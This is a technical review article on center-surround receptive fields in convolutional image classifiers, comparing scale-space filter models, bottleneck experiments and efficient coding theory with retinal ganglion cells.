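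The remaining process spreads brightness through the image the way heat spreads through a metal plate. When all directions are treated equally, it follows the equation ∂L/∂s = ½∇²L, where L is the blurred image and s is the amount of blur. The solution is convolution with a Gaussian of variance s = σ². If directions can be treated differently, elongated Gaussians are also allowed. Differentiating a blurred image gives the same result as blurring a differentiated one, so Gaussian derivatives keep the desirable properties of the blur.

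This argument makes no reference to the eye, and Lindeberg uses recordings only afterwards, as a check. *Normative theory of visual receptive fields* (Lindeberg, 2017) models center-surround cells in the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus as a plain Laplacian of Gaussian. This filter is close to a DoG because widening a Gaussian slightly changes it by an amount proportional to its Laplacian.

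The theory supports the formula for Filter 8, a plain Gaussian, much better than the one for Filter 7. Filter 7 sharpens the image, which makes bright spots brighter, and the fourth requirement doesn't allow a blur to do that. You can build a sharpening filter from parts the theory allows, by subtracting a Laplacian of Gaussian from a copy of the input, but the four requirements don't fix the proportions or explain why a network would use this mixture. Lindeberg's model of the retina also doesn't include the copy of the input.

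### The formulas

A kernel has weights only at grid points, so Lindeberg and colleagues needed a Gaussian defined on a grid. Lindeberg (2023) showed in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* that sampling the continuous Gaussian at each grid point works poorly for standard deviations (σ) below about 0.75 grid steps. The weights can add up to more than 1, and the kernel is narrower than its σ implies.

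The better choice is the discrete Gaussian, which solves the heat equation on the grid itself. Its weight n steps from the middle, in one dimension, is

T(n) = exp(−σ²)·Iₙ(σ²)

where Iₙ is a modified Bessel function, a standard function available in mathematical software. The weights are never negative, they add up to exactly 1 on an unlimited grid, and their variance is exactly σ². Multiplying a horizontal and a vertical copy gives the two-dimensional kernel. The models of the eight filters are as follows, with widths in grid steps:

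| Filters | Model | Fitted σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | difference between neighboring weights of a discrete Gaussian | 0.46 to 0.76 |
| 5–6 | half the difference between weights two steps apart | 0.89 to 1.11 |
| 7 | copy of the input minus γ times a Laplacian of Gaussian | 0.65 to 0.68, with γ about 0.52 |
| 8 | discrete Gaussian | about 0.61 |

Filters 1–6 are thus first differences of a blurred input, taken along a row or a column. The Gaussians are very narrow. One with σ = 0.61 has half its weight on the middle point, so Filter 8 mostly passes its input on.

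### Six ways to fit, and what they do to accuracy

Lindeberg and colleagues compared six ways of choosing the widths. Methods A and B match the spread of the weights. They take the absolute value of every weight and calculate the horizontal and vertical variance, giving less importance to the outer weights, where the learned filters are noisy. Method A converts this spread into σ with formulas for continuous Gaussians, and Method B uses the discrete kernels. Methods C and D minimize the difference between model and filter, using absolute differences in C and squared differences in D. C1 and D1 allow different horizontal and vertical widths, while C2 and D2 use one width for both.

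They then replaced each trained kernel in ConvNeXtV2-Tiny by its best match among the fitted filters, with a free scale and offset as in the original search, and measured ImageNet accuracy without retraining:

| Method | A | B | C1 | C2 | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 64.0 | 65.7 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 62.3 | 63.8 |

Method B did best, but its formulas still scored 11 points below the eight learned filters they describe, which had reached 76.7% in the same kind of test. Lindeberg and colleagues conclude that scale-space filters approximate the learned ones "very well", which is hard to reconcile with this loss.

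The network did worse with D1 than with D2, even though D1 can take every form D2 can, and more, and so should match the weights at least as closely. One possible reason is that Lindeberg and colleagues fixed each filter's amplitude and base level before fitting. They acknowledge that searching over all the parameters together might have given better fits.

Filters 1–4 probably cause much of the loss. A difference between neighbors has two lobes of equal size, but in the published weights of Filter 1, the largest weight is 0.94 and the opposing weight beside it is only −0.23. The cosine similarity between this filter and its Method B model is about 0.84. A kernel that copies its input from one grid step away has a similarity of 0.95 to the filter after mean-centering, without any fitting. Filter 1, at least, is closer to a shifted copy than to an edge detector, so the label "derivative" is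 misleading.

Retraining removed almost all of the gap. With the Method B filters frozen and everything else trained for 300 epochs, the network averaged 82.54% over three runs, compared with 82.70% for the learned eight and 82.79% for ordinary training. The three runs with each frozen set varied by only 0.02 to 0.03 points, so the learned eight probably have a real but very small advantage over the Method B filters. This is good evidence that the formulas are sufficient for ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, but weaker evidence that they describe what the network learned, because the other weights could adapt to whichever filters were frozen.

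Making the widths trainable raised accuracy only to 82.61%. The widths of Filters 1–7 mostly stayed near their averages of 0.5 to 0.7, but those of the Gaussian varied a lot, with a mean of about 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its 4,176 kernels therefore range from ones that barely change their input to fairly broad blurs. These widths aren't directly comparable with the fitted ones, because PyTorch lacks the Bessel functions needed for the discrete Gaussian, so Lindeberg and colleagues had to train with the sampled Gaussian instead. At σ = 0.61, the sampled Gaussian peaks at 0.43 and the discrete one at 0.51.

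### How a blur acquires a surround

Before searching for the eight filters, Babaiee and colleagues subtracted each kernel's average weight from every weight in that kernel.

The weights of the discrete Gaussian with σ = 0.61 on a 7×7 grid add up to 1, so their average is 1/49, or about 0.02. Subtracting this average barely changes the peak, but most of the outer weights are smaller than 0.02 and become negative. Scaling the result to length 1, as Babaiee and colleagues did, gives the fourth column below.

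| Position | Gaussian | Mean-centered | Scaled to length 1 | Published Filter 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Beside the middle | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.15 to 0.16 |
| Diagonal neighbor | 0.02 | −0.003 | −0.01 | −0.01 to −0.03 |
| Two steps along a row or column | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Corner | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

After processing, 44 of the 49 weights are negative, and they exactly cancel the five positive ones. The original filter only blurs, but the processed weights have an excitatory center and a broad inhibitory surround, so someone who saw only those weights could reasonably call the filter an on-center cell.

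The processed Gaussian blur and the published Filter 8 have a cosine similarity of 0.997, so a Gaussian accounts very well for that filter's shape. But a trained kernel with a weak, even surround would look the same after mean-centering, which removes the information needed to tell the two apart. This ambiguity also applies to Filter 7.

### The base level behind the word "sharpening"

Lindeberg and colleagues noticed that the published weights sum to zero and traced this to the search procedure. A Gaussian's weights should sum to 1, so they restored a base level to Filters 7 and 8 before fitting. They added to each filter the constant that made its absolute weights as compact as possible, then rescaled it so that its weights summed to 1.

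For Filter 8, the constant was 0.039, and the result is close to the blur in the table's "Gaussian" column. For Filter 7, it was 0.012, which gives a middle weight of about 1.7 and a surround that adds up to about −0.7. That is a sharpening filter, but its strength depends heavily on the constant:

- Adding 0.020 instead would give a middle weight of 1.02, with other weights that nearly cancel each other. The filter would be close to a plain copy.
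- Adding 0.002 would make the total weight only a tenth of the middle weight. The filter would then have almost the balance of cat X cell 68.

All three versions are identical after mean-centering, so the published weights can't show which is right.

The rule for choosing the constant also assumes that the true kernel has nothing in its outskirts, because making a filter compact pushes them toward zero. But on a small grid, a ganglion cell's broad surround would put small negative weights there, and the rule would tend to remove some of these as if they were an artifact. The restored filters are therefore not evidence that the trained kernels lacked a broad surround.

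Lindeberg and colleagues restored a base level only for Filters 7 and 8. They modeled Filters 1–6 as differences, which sum to zero by definition, but mean-centering had already forced those filters to sum to zero. This may partly explain the mismatch in Filter 1, since a shifted copy would have had a total weight of 1 before mean-centering.

### Blur, sharpening and DoG compared

Frequency responses show what is at stake in the base level. They give the strength with which a filter passes on stripes of different widths. *Separable time-causal and time-recursive spatio-temporal receptive fields* gives the formula for the discrete Gaussian. For vertical stripes that repeat every p grid steps, with u = sin²(π/p), the responses are:

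- blur: exp(−2σ²u)
- sharpening filter: 1 + 4γu·exp(−2σ²u)

A uniform input has no stripes, so u = 0 and both filters respond with 1. As the stripes get finer, the blur's response falls and the sharpening filter's rises. The table also includes the same blur after mean-centering and two DoGs on an unlimited grid, whose centers each have a characteristic radius of one grid step and a total weight of 1.

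| Filter | Uniform input | Stripes every 16 steps | Every 8 | Every 4 | Every 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (model of Filter 8) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| The same blur, mean-centered | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Sharpening (model of Filter 7) | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 1.67 | 1.85 |
| Balanced DoG, width ratio 1.6 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| DoG with average macaque P cell ratios | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

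Mean-centering changes the blur's function as well as its appearance. The original blur responds most strongly to uniform light, while the mean-centered version gives no response to it and responds most strongly to stripes of medium width, as a balanced DoG does. If the trained kernels were blurs, a researcher who inferred Filter 8's function from its published weights would wrongly conclude that it doesn't respond to uniform light.

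The sharpening filter keeps uniform light and amplifies fine detail. The average macaque cell also keeps part of its response to uniform light, so in this respect it is more like the sharpening filter than a balanced DoG. The cell differs from the sharpening filter in that it blurs away fine stripes, but this difference depends on the size of the cell's center relative to a grid step.

With a small enough center, a difference of Gaussians closely matches the sharpening filter fitted to Filter 7. Subtracting a discrete Gaussian with σ = 0.92 and total weight 1.54 from one with σ = 0.31 and total weight 2.54 gives a middle weight of 1.71, compared with 1.73 in the sharpening filter. Every other weight is within about 0.005 of its counterpart. This difference of Gaussians has a width ratio of 3 and a surround strength of 0.61.

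The ratio is near the bottom of the range for cat X cells, and the surround strength is close to the macaque average of 0.55. The "sharpening filter" is therefore closer to measured ganglion cells than the Ricker wavelet that Babaiee and colleagues drew for Filter 7 or the Laplacian of Gaussian in Lindeberg's retinal model, both of which have a total weight of zero. But the surround strength follows from the constant that Lindeberg and colleagues chose to add, so it can't support a claim about the retina until someone measures it in the trained kernels.

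### Would a retinal surround fit?

A 7×7 grid cuts off most of a typical ganglion cell's surround, even at the small widths fitted here. If Filter 8 (σ = 0.61) were the center of an average macaque P cell, only about 37% of the surround's weight would fall on the grid. Using the lowest surround-to-center width ratio for cat cells instead, almost all of the surround's weight would fall on the grid.

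With a narrower center, more of the surround fits on the grid. *Asymmetries around the visual field* describes a model of midget ganglion cells in which the center's σ is a third of the spacing between cones and the surround's σ is six times the center's. The center and surround are weighted 0.64 to 0.36. If one grid step represents the spacing between cones, the surround has a σ of 2 steps, and about 85% of it fits on a 7×7 grid. The center is nearly the same size as in the DoG version of Filter 7, but the surround is about twice as wide.

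The grid therefore had room for a wider surround than the fitted one. It is hard to tell from Filter 7 whether the trained kernels have this wider surround, because it would be very faint. After mean-centering, a kernel with the proportions of the midget-cell model has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with Filter 7. A plain copy also reaches 0.99, and the fitted sharpening filter reaches 0.997. The sharpening filter is expected to match best because it is the only one with parameters fitted to these weights, but all three are reasonable descriptions.

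### When a bias can replace the base level

Lindeberg and colleagues argue that the base level doesn't matter much, because the network's bias terms can compensate for it. Bias terms can do this only if the 49 input values under the kernel have the same sum at every position in every image.

This can be roughly true deep in a network. If earlier layers have removed slow variations from a channel and left only fine texture around a steady average, the local sum hardly changes and a bias can absorb it. It isn't true for a channel that carries something like brightness or the amount of texture, which differs between sky and grass. There, the base level determines whether the kernel outputs the local average or discards it.

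There is a weaker version of the argument that holds more widely. Each ConvNeXt block adds its input to its output, so the local average still reaches later layers even if every kernel in the block ignores it. A network trained from the start with the wrong base levels could learn to use this other route. The experiments with frozen filters fit this idea. The published eight sum to zero, while the fitted Filters 7 and 8 sum to 1, and networks trained with either set ended up within 0.2 points of each other. (This assumes that the frozen filters followed their formulas exactly and that the trainable bias was an ordinary one, neither of which is certain.)

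The replacement test without retraining could show what the trained kernels do, as distinct from what a network can learn to do without. In its current form, however, the test restores each kernel's original average through the offset b. Setting b to zero and adjusting only the biases would show how much that average matters. If accuracy stayed near 65.7%, Lindeberg and colleagues would be right to treat the average as inessential. If accuracy collapsed, the average would be part of how the trained kernels function, and any comparison with ganglion cells would have to include it.

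### Signs of the pixel grid

Some features of the eight filters have no counterpart in scale-space theory or in the retina, and the grid is their most likely source. In filters 1–4, the absolute weights are centered 0.56 to 0.69 steps from the middle of the kernel, along a row or a column. The smallest difference on a grid, −1 next to +1, has its midpoint half a step from either point, so a network using the finest derivative its grid allows would have an offset near 0.5. The measured offsets are somewhat larger because the lobes are unequal. A filter that only shifted its input by one step would have an offset of 1.

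Lindeberg and colleagues point out that such off-center differences are useful because they can be combined. Adding the left and right versions gives a centered first derivative, and subtracting one from the other gives a second derivative, so four filters can replace eight. Because each filter acts on a different channel, though, this explanation applies only to the kernels as a population, and it assumes that related channels carry similar signals.

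The filters are also closely aligned with the rows and columns. In a tilted filter, the horizontal and vertical positions of the weights would covary. Filter 5 has a horizontal variance of 3.8 and a vertical variance of 1.8, but a covariance of only −0.01. The other seven filters are similar. In scale-space theory, these two directions are not special, and Lindeberg's 2026 account predicts receptive fields in many orientations, like those of cells in the visual cortex.

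Alignment with the horizontal and vertical axes needn't limit what the network can detect, since a weighted sum of a horizontal and a vertical derivative gives a first derivative in any direction. Second derivatives in any direction also need a mixed derivative, which responds to diagonal structure. Lindeberg and colleagues suggest adding it as a ninth filter, but they haven't tested whether it improves accuracy. A clear gain would mean that the eight filters the search found don't include everything a network can use.

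When Lindeberg and colleagues matched every trained kernel to one of the eight models, 1,080 kernels matched vertical derivatives and only 453 matched horizontal ones. The square grid can't explain this imbalance because its rows and columns are equivalent, so the cause must be the photographs or the training procedure. Photographs have a consistent up and down, with sky above and ground below. Standard ImageNet training also mirrors images left to right at random, which may make horizontal derivatives less useful.

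## Image classifiers with a narrow channel like the optic nerve

The studies of ConvNeXt examined kernels after training, so they offer little evidence on why center-surround shapes arise. Changing one part of a network and checking whether the shape appears is a more direct test. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) did this with a layer that represents the optic nerve. They also measured receptive fields in the image, as physiologists do, instead of judging kernels by their weights.

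### The network and its bottleneck

The network's first two convolutional layers model the retina. The later layers model the ventral stream, the brain's pathway for recognizing objects. They consist of up to four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. All the convolutions are regular rather than depthwise, with 9×9 kernels, and a rectifier follows each one.

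Every convolutional layer has 32 channels except the second, which is the output of the model retina. Lindsey and colleagues gave this layer 1, 2 or 4 channels and compared the results with a control network in which it also had 32. They trained the networks for 20 epochs to classify grayscale CIFAR-10 images, and ran each design ten times from different random starting weights.

This bottleneck is much milder than the eye's hundredfold reduction from receptors to ganglion cells. The convolutions move one pixel at a time, so a single channel has as many units as the image has pixels (1,024). Even the tightest bottleneck therefore has room for a complete copy of the image, and is narrow only compared with the 32 channels on either side.

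Lindsey and colleagues found a unit's receptive field by feeding the network a blank image and computing the gradient of the unit's output. The gradient gives each pixel a weight, which is how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. For faint stimuli, this method is mathematically equivalent to a common laboratory method, in which experimenters show an animal random flicker and average the patterns that came just before each nerve impulse. The gradient includes the effects of both retinal layers, so the field can be up to 17 pixels wide.

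### Round fields at the bottleneck, oriented fields after it

In the control network, the second layer had mostly oriented receptive fields, like those of cells in the visual cortex. With 4, 2 or 1 channels, the second layer had center-surround fields, and the oriented ones appeared in the third layer. Mammals have the same order, with center-surround fields in the retina and oriented ones in the cortex. The images and the task were the same for all the networks, so the number of channels must have made the difference.

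For networks with one channel at the bottleneck and two later convolutional layers, Lindsey and colleagues also measured how round the fields were. They found the bar of light that best excited each field, then calculated the ratio between the strongest response at that orientation and the strongest response at right angles to it. A perfectly round field would give a ratio of 1.

| Receptive fields | Average ratio |
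|---|---|
| Output of the model retina | 1.56 |
| First layer after the retina | 3.05 |
| Second layer after the retina | 2.57 |
| Random noise, for comparison | 1.97 |

The retinal fields are clearly rounder than noise, though not perfectly round. A plain blur would also have a ratio of 1, so the ratio doesn't show that the surround opposes the center. The pictures of the fields are the evidence for that. Like Babaiee and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues didn't fit a difference of Gaussians, although a 17-pixel field has room for a fairly broad surround.

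The result held after several changes to the network. When Lindsey and colleagues added a second narrow layer to represent the lateral geniculate nucleus, both narrow layers had center-surround fields and the next layer had oriented ones. The pattern also held when they divided each unit's output by the activity around it, roughly as real neurons do.

All the units in a channel share a kernel, much as all the ganglion cells of one type do the same job, so removing channels reduces both the number of units and the number of cell types. In another variation, Lindsey and colleagues kept the number of units in the model retina small but let every unit have its own weights. This network had too many weights to train from scratch, so they first trained the 32-channel control and then replaced its first two layers. Center-surround fields still emerged. When the researchers grouped the units by their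 responses to 10,000 images, the units formed two clusters, one on-center and one off-center.

These clusters match on and off ganglion cells better than ConvNeXt's on-center and off-center kernels do, because here a rectifier follows the kernel, so the kernel's sign matters.

### What changes with the depth of the later layers

Networks with one to four convolutional layers after the retina had receptive fields of the same general shape at the bottleneck, but their units behaved differently. When there were no convolutional layers after the retina, the receptive fields varied from run to run and were hard to interpret.

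Lindsey and colleagues tested how well a weighted sum of the pixels could predict each retinal unit's response to photographs. The predictions were better in networks with more layers after the retina, and in the deepest networks with one retinal channel, the weighted sum explained about 90% of the variation. The retinal output of deep networks also made the image easier to reconstruct, but the classes harder to tell apart, than that of shallow networks.

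The proposed explanation is a trade-off. If few layers follow the retina, it has to begin recognition itself, but if many follow, it does better to pass on as much of the image as possible. This seems plausible for the networks. It also means that two units can have similar center-surround fields even though one mostly transmits the image and the other has started to classify it, so you can't tell what a unit does from its field alone.

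Even the nearly linear retinas made it easier for the next layer to separate the classes. Lindsey and colleagues replaced one of these retinas with its best linear approximation, froze it, and retrained the later layers. The next layer still separated the classes much better than the first layer of a network trained directly on the images. The researchers think an important reason is that the filter whitens the images, which means it evens out the strengths of coarse and fine patterns.

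Lindsey and colleagues also predict that animals with less brain devoted to vision should have less linear retinas. The most common ganglion cells in primates, the midget cells, are fairly linear, while the most common type in mice (13% of the total) seems to detect predators overhead. But cats and primates also have strongly nonlinear types, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about differences between species.

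### Testing units with gratings and colors

A gradient at a blank image describes a unit's response to very faint stimuli. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, instead showed the network strong stimuli and recorded the responses, as a physiologist would. They used the design of Lindsey and colleagues but trained it on color images, with 1 to 32 channels at the bottleneck. They classified each unit as follows:

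1. Record its response to a black image, as a baseline.
2. Show it high-contrast gray gratings with many orientations, stripe widths and positions. If some gratings raise the response above the baseline and others lower it below, the unit is spatially opponent. If the response changes in only one direction, the unit is non-opponent, and if it never changes, the unit is unresponsive.
3. Do the same with uniform patches of every hue. A unit that some hues excite and others inhibit is color opponent.
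4. Call the unit double opponent if it is opponent in both tests.

When the gratings run from black to white, a linear filter passes the spatial test for opponency if it responds more strongly to stripes of some width than to uniform light. A plain blur fails and the average macaque P cell passes, so the test can detect the difference that mean-centering removed from the ConvNeXt kernels.

The test doesn't distinguish center-surround units from edge detectors, though, because both respond better to stripes than to uniform light. Harris and colleagues point out that a center-surround unit should respond to its best stripe width at any orientation, but their counts of opponent units include both kinds.

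Harris and colleagues found that nearly 100% of the units in a one-channel bottleneck were color opponent. When the bottleneck had any small number of channels, the vast majority of its units were spatially opponent, while most units in the next layer were spatially non-opponent. As the bottleneck widened, the proportion of spatially opponent units became about equal across layers, and up to half the units were non-opponent for color. The figure of nearly 100% is based on few cases, because a one-channel layer has only one kind of unit, so ten runs of a design provide only ten.

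Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, extended the work to 2,490 networks in nine settings. The training images had a strong effect on the units at the bottleneck:

| Training images | Opponent units at the bottleneck |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 in grayscale | spatial opponency much as with color images |
| CIFAR-10 with shuffled color channels | most color opponency gone, spatial opponency still there |
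| Images cut into squares and rearranged | both kinds somewhat less common |
| Photographs of house numbers | spatial opponency common, color opponency much rarer than with CIFAR-10 |

Color opponency thus depends on the images having consistent colors that help with the task. Color is little help in reading house numbers.

In 2019, Harris and colleagues also found that each later layer they added shifted the whole pattern of opponent and non-opponent layers one layer deeper. In the larger study, opponent units were most common in the second-to-last convolutional layer and rarer in the last. Some of the pattern therefore depends on a layer's distance from the network's output, and this distance has no obvious counterpart in the retina.

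Rectifiers also complicate the test, because if a unit's response to black is zero, no stimulus can lower it. Even a perfect center-surround unit would then count as non-opponent. This may be why Harris and colleagues found no opponent units in untrained networks. If the bias terms started at zero, every unit's baseline was zero and none could have counted as opponent. They also tested networks whose random weights had the same mean and variance as trained ones. Some units there were opponent, but they weren't concentrated in particular layers, which is better evidence that training produces the arrangement seen in trained networks.

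In one network with four bottleneck channels, the gradient and grating results conflicted. In the gradient pictures, three units looked like gray edge detectors, and the fourth looked like a center-surround unit with a reddish center and a bluish surround, or the reverse. But the three edge detectors turned out to be double opponent. The fourth unit was spatially non-opponent, since every grating raised its response, and it was also non-opponent for color.

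Harris and colleagues blame noise in the pictures and the lack of information about inhibition. The pictures are scaled for display, which can hide the sign of the weights, just as scaling kernels to 0–1 did in *Neural Echos*. If red light in the middle and blue light around it both excited the unit, the picture could look center-surround even though no part of the field was inhibitory.

### Center-surround units in an ordinary classifier

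Units with center-surround preferences also appear in networks that nobody designed to resemble an eye. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet, into families. One family, "color center-surround", has units in the third, fourth and fifth layers that prefer one color in the middle and a different one around it.

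Olah and colleagues identified the units by hand, using feature visualizations (images that a program adjusts to excite a unit as strongly as possible), photographs that excited the unit, and the weights that connect it to the layers before and after. They describe the families as ad hoc, and say that some are probably real while others are only convenient. They studied some units in detail but spent only a few minutes on many others.

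This evidence is broader than a picture of a kernel because it covers responses and connections. However, images that excite a unit don't show what inhibits it, and Olah and colleagues didn't compare responses with a baseline as Harris and colleagues did. The layers also follow a different order than in the visual system. InceptionV1's first layer consists mostly of edge filters and color-contrast filters, and the center-surround units come after them.

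The first layer does resemble on and off cells in one way, because its edge filters almost always come in pairs with opposite signs. A network with rectifiers needs such pairs.

### A center-surround kernel without a center-surround field

A small example shows how a kernel's weights can mislead. Take an image that is just a row of pixels. The first layer has the kernel (−1, 0, 1), so its output at each position is the pixel on the right minus the pixel on the left, which signals edges. The second layer applies the center-surround kernel (−1, 2, −1) to this edge signal. If I is the brightness of a pixel and e is the edge signal, the output at position 0 is

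−e(−1) + 2e(0) − e(1)

= −[I(0) − I(−2)] + 2[I(1) − I(−1)] − [I(2) − I(0)]

= I(−2) − 2I(−1) + 2I(1) − I(2)

The two terms for the middle pixel cancel. The table compares this receptive field with the one the same kernel would have if applied directly to the image.

| Pixel | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel applied to the image | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Kernel applied to the edge signal | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

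A spot of light on the middle pixel, which would excite an on-center cell, has no effect on the second unit. A spot one step to the right excites it, and a spot one step to the left inhibits it by the same amount. These opposite signs resemble those of an edge detector, even though the kernel is a textbook center-surround.

Conversely, a unit can have a center-surround receptive field even if none of its kernels is center-surround. Suppose one channel carries the image and another carries its negative. If a unit applies the kernel (0, 2, 0) to the first channel and (1, 0, 1) to the second, and adds the results, its receptive field is (−1, 2, −1), which is center-surround. A network like ResNet50 could have units of this kind despite its noisy-looking kernels.

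Rectifiers also make a unit's response depend on the strength of the stimulus. If the edge signal in the earlier example is given a bias of 5 and then rectified, the three edge values in the dark are all 5, and the output is −5 + 10 − 5 = 0. A spot of brightness 1 on the middle pixel changes the edge values to 6, 5 and 4, and the output is still 0. A spot of brightness 10 would change them to 15, 5 and −5, but the rectifier replaces the −5 with 0, so the output is −15 + 10 − 0 = −5. The gradient for the middle pixel is therefore zero at a blank image, even though a bright enough spot there inhibits the unit.

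Computing the gradient at other images shows how much this matters. Lindsey and colleagues tried random images in their one-channel networks, and the fields at the retinal output barely changed, so the gradient seems to be a fair summary of those units. The fields two layers later changed several times as much.

### What the bottleneck explains

The bottleneck experiment is better evidence about why center-surround fields arise than anything from the clustering studies, because Lindsey and colleagues changed a possible cause and the fields changed with it. Narrowing one layer is enough to produce these fields in this network, but that doesn't show that the optic nerve is why the retina has them.

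Lindsey and colleagues chose the bottleneck because the eye has one, and they knew what kind of field a successful model should produce. They also tried adding noise to the images and penalizing activity in the model retina. Earlier work on efficient coding had obtained center-surround fields from similar assumptions, but in this network, without a bottleneck, the fields remained oriented. So more than one constraint can produce center-surround fields, and whether a given one does depends on the rest of the model.

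Hanut and Kadmon (2025), in *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, question whether the narrow channel is the cause even in the network. In ordinary training, errors at the output travel backward through the same connections that carry the image forward. A narrow layer therefore restricts the error signal as well as the image. Hanut and Kadmon gave the error signal its own connections, which let them narrow either path alone. Together with the original experiment, this gives four cases:

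| Path for the image | Path for the error signal | Fields at the model retina's output |
|---|---|---|
| wide | wide | mostly oriented |
| narrow | narrow | center-surround |
| wide | narrow | center-surround |
| narrow | wide | oriented |

In these networks, the receptive fields depended on the error signal, not on how many channels carried the image, which is a serious problem for the optic-nerve explanation. Hanut and Kadmon point out that there is no evidence that error signals travel from the brain back to the retina. Lindsey and colleagues use training as a stand-in for natural selection, which doesn't send errors backward through neurons either.

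The result isn't conclusive. Hanut and Kadmon present it through pictures of example fields, and changing the learning rule may also change how good a solution the network finds. If the narrow network with oriented fields classifies images less accurately than the one with center-surround fields, center-surround fields could still be the best use of a narrow channel. Comparing the two networks at equal accuracy would help separate these explanations.

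The bottleneck also can't easily explain the kernels in ConvNeXt, because nothing compresses the image before the first depthwise layer. The patch layer that precedes it turns the 48 numbers in each block of color pixels into 96. InceptionV1's first color center-surround units likewise come before the layers where some of its branches sharply reduce the number of channels.

Evidence from larger images is limited. When Harris and colleagues trained the network on ImageNet at 128×128 pixels, opponent units became more common at the tightest bottlenecks, but the effect faded quickly as the bottleneck widened. The networks reached only 5% to 20% accuracy, so they had hardly learned the task. On a six-class set of landscape and city scenes, where accuracy reached 80%, opponent units were much more common at the bottleneck. The next two layers were nearly identical to each other except when the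 bottleneck had a single channel.

Hanut and Kadmon's experiment seems to be the only recent follow-up, and it uses a network similar to the original small one. Nobody appears to have repeated the bottleneck experiment on a large, modern classifier.

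## Deriving the center-surround shape from image statistics and noise

Lindsey and colleagues got center-surround receptive fields by training a network. Decades earlier, neuroscientists had calculated the same shape from the efficient coding hypothesis. Attneave and Barlow proposed this hypothesis in the 1950s and 1960s, and it holds that early sensory cells transmit as much information as they can with limited resources. The calculation relies on the facts that neighboring points in natural images tend to have similar brightness and that the signals are noisy. If the calculation also applies in the deep layers of a classifier, the kernels there could have the same shape as ganglion cells' receptive fields for the same reason.

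### Predicting a point from its neighbors

Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs (1982) proposed in *Predictive coding* that the surround predicts the signal in the center. The average signal from neighboring receptors is a good estimate of the center signal, so the cell subtracts it and transmits only the error. Because the errors are usually small, the cell can amplify them above the noise that later stages add.

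A small example shows how this depends on light. Suppose a receptor has four neighbors, each receptor's signal has a variance of 1, and any two of the signals have a correlation of 0.9. Each receptor also has its own noise, with variance n. The best prediction of the center is the neighbors' average multiplied by

w = 0.9 / (0.925 + n/4)

where 0.925 is the variance of the average of four such signals. The number w is the surround strength. Relative to the signal, the variance of photon noise (the randomness in how many particles of light arrive) is inversely proportional to the light level, so dimmer light means a larger n.

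| | Bright | 100 times dimmer | 1,000 times dimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance n | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| Surround strength w | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Spread of the output, relative to the center alone | 37% | 81% | 99% |

In bright light, subtracting the prediction reduces the range the cell has to transmit by almost two-thirds. In dim light, the neighbors' signals are mostly noise, and subtracting them in full would add too much of it to the cell's output, so the best surround is weak. If more distant neighbors are available, the best surround also spreads out, because averaging over more receptors reduces the noise.

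The surround is always weaker than the center here, as it was in all the cat cells Enroth-Cugell and Robson measured. But measuring the surround's strength isn't enough to identify its cause. The macaque average of 0.55 would follow from a correlation of 0.9 with noise almost three times as strong as the signal, or from a correlation of about 0.23 with no noise.

### From natural images to a band of frequencies

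Atick and Redlich (1990), in *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing*, approached the problem through spatial frequencies. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, gives a version that is easier to follow:

1. In natural scenes, the amplitude at spatial frequency f falls roughly as 1/f. If it is 1 at 1 cycle per degree, it is 0.1 at 10 cycles per degree.
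2. Signals that partly repeat each other waste capacity, so the retina should make its outputs as independent as possible. For linear filters, this means whitening the image, or evening out the amplitudes. The gain (the factor by which the filter multiplies each frequency) must rise in proportion to f. A gain of 1 at 1 cycle per degree and 10 at 10 cycles per degree makes both outputs equal to 1.
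3. Photon noise has about the same amplitude at every frequency. If that amplitude is 0.05, whitening turns it into 0.05 at 1 cycle per degree, 0.5 at 10 and 2 at 40. Above 20 cycles per degree, the output would be mostly noise.
4. The gain should therefore fall again at high frequencies, where the noise is stronger than the image.

The result is a band-pass filter, which responds best to intermediate frequencies. In units of contrast, Atick's solution amounts to

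g(f) = T·√(S/(S + N)) / √(T²S + N₀)

Here S = 1/f² is the power (squared amplitude) of the image, N is the power of the photon noise, and N₀ is the power of the noise added after the receptors. T = exp(−(f/22)^1.4) describes the blur of a primate's optics. When noise and blur are low, g is close to 1/√S, which equals f, as whitening requires. The square root in the numerator lowers the gain where photon noise dominates.

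The next table gives the gain as a percentage of its peak at each light level. The noise values are illustrative. N₀ is 0.04, and N is 0.0025 in bright light and grows as the light dims.

| Cycles per degree | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 7 | 15 | 29 | 55 | 88 | 98 | 61 |
| 1,000 times dimmer | 41 | 70 | 94 | 99 | 84 | 50 | 18 |
| 100,000 times dimmer | 98 | 100 | 99 | 93 | 76 | 45 | 16 |

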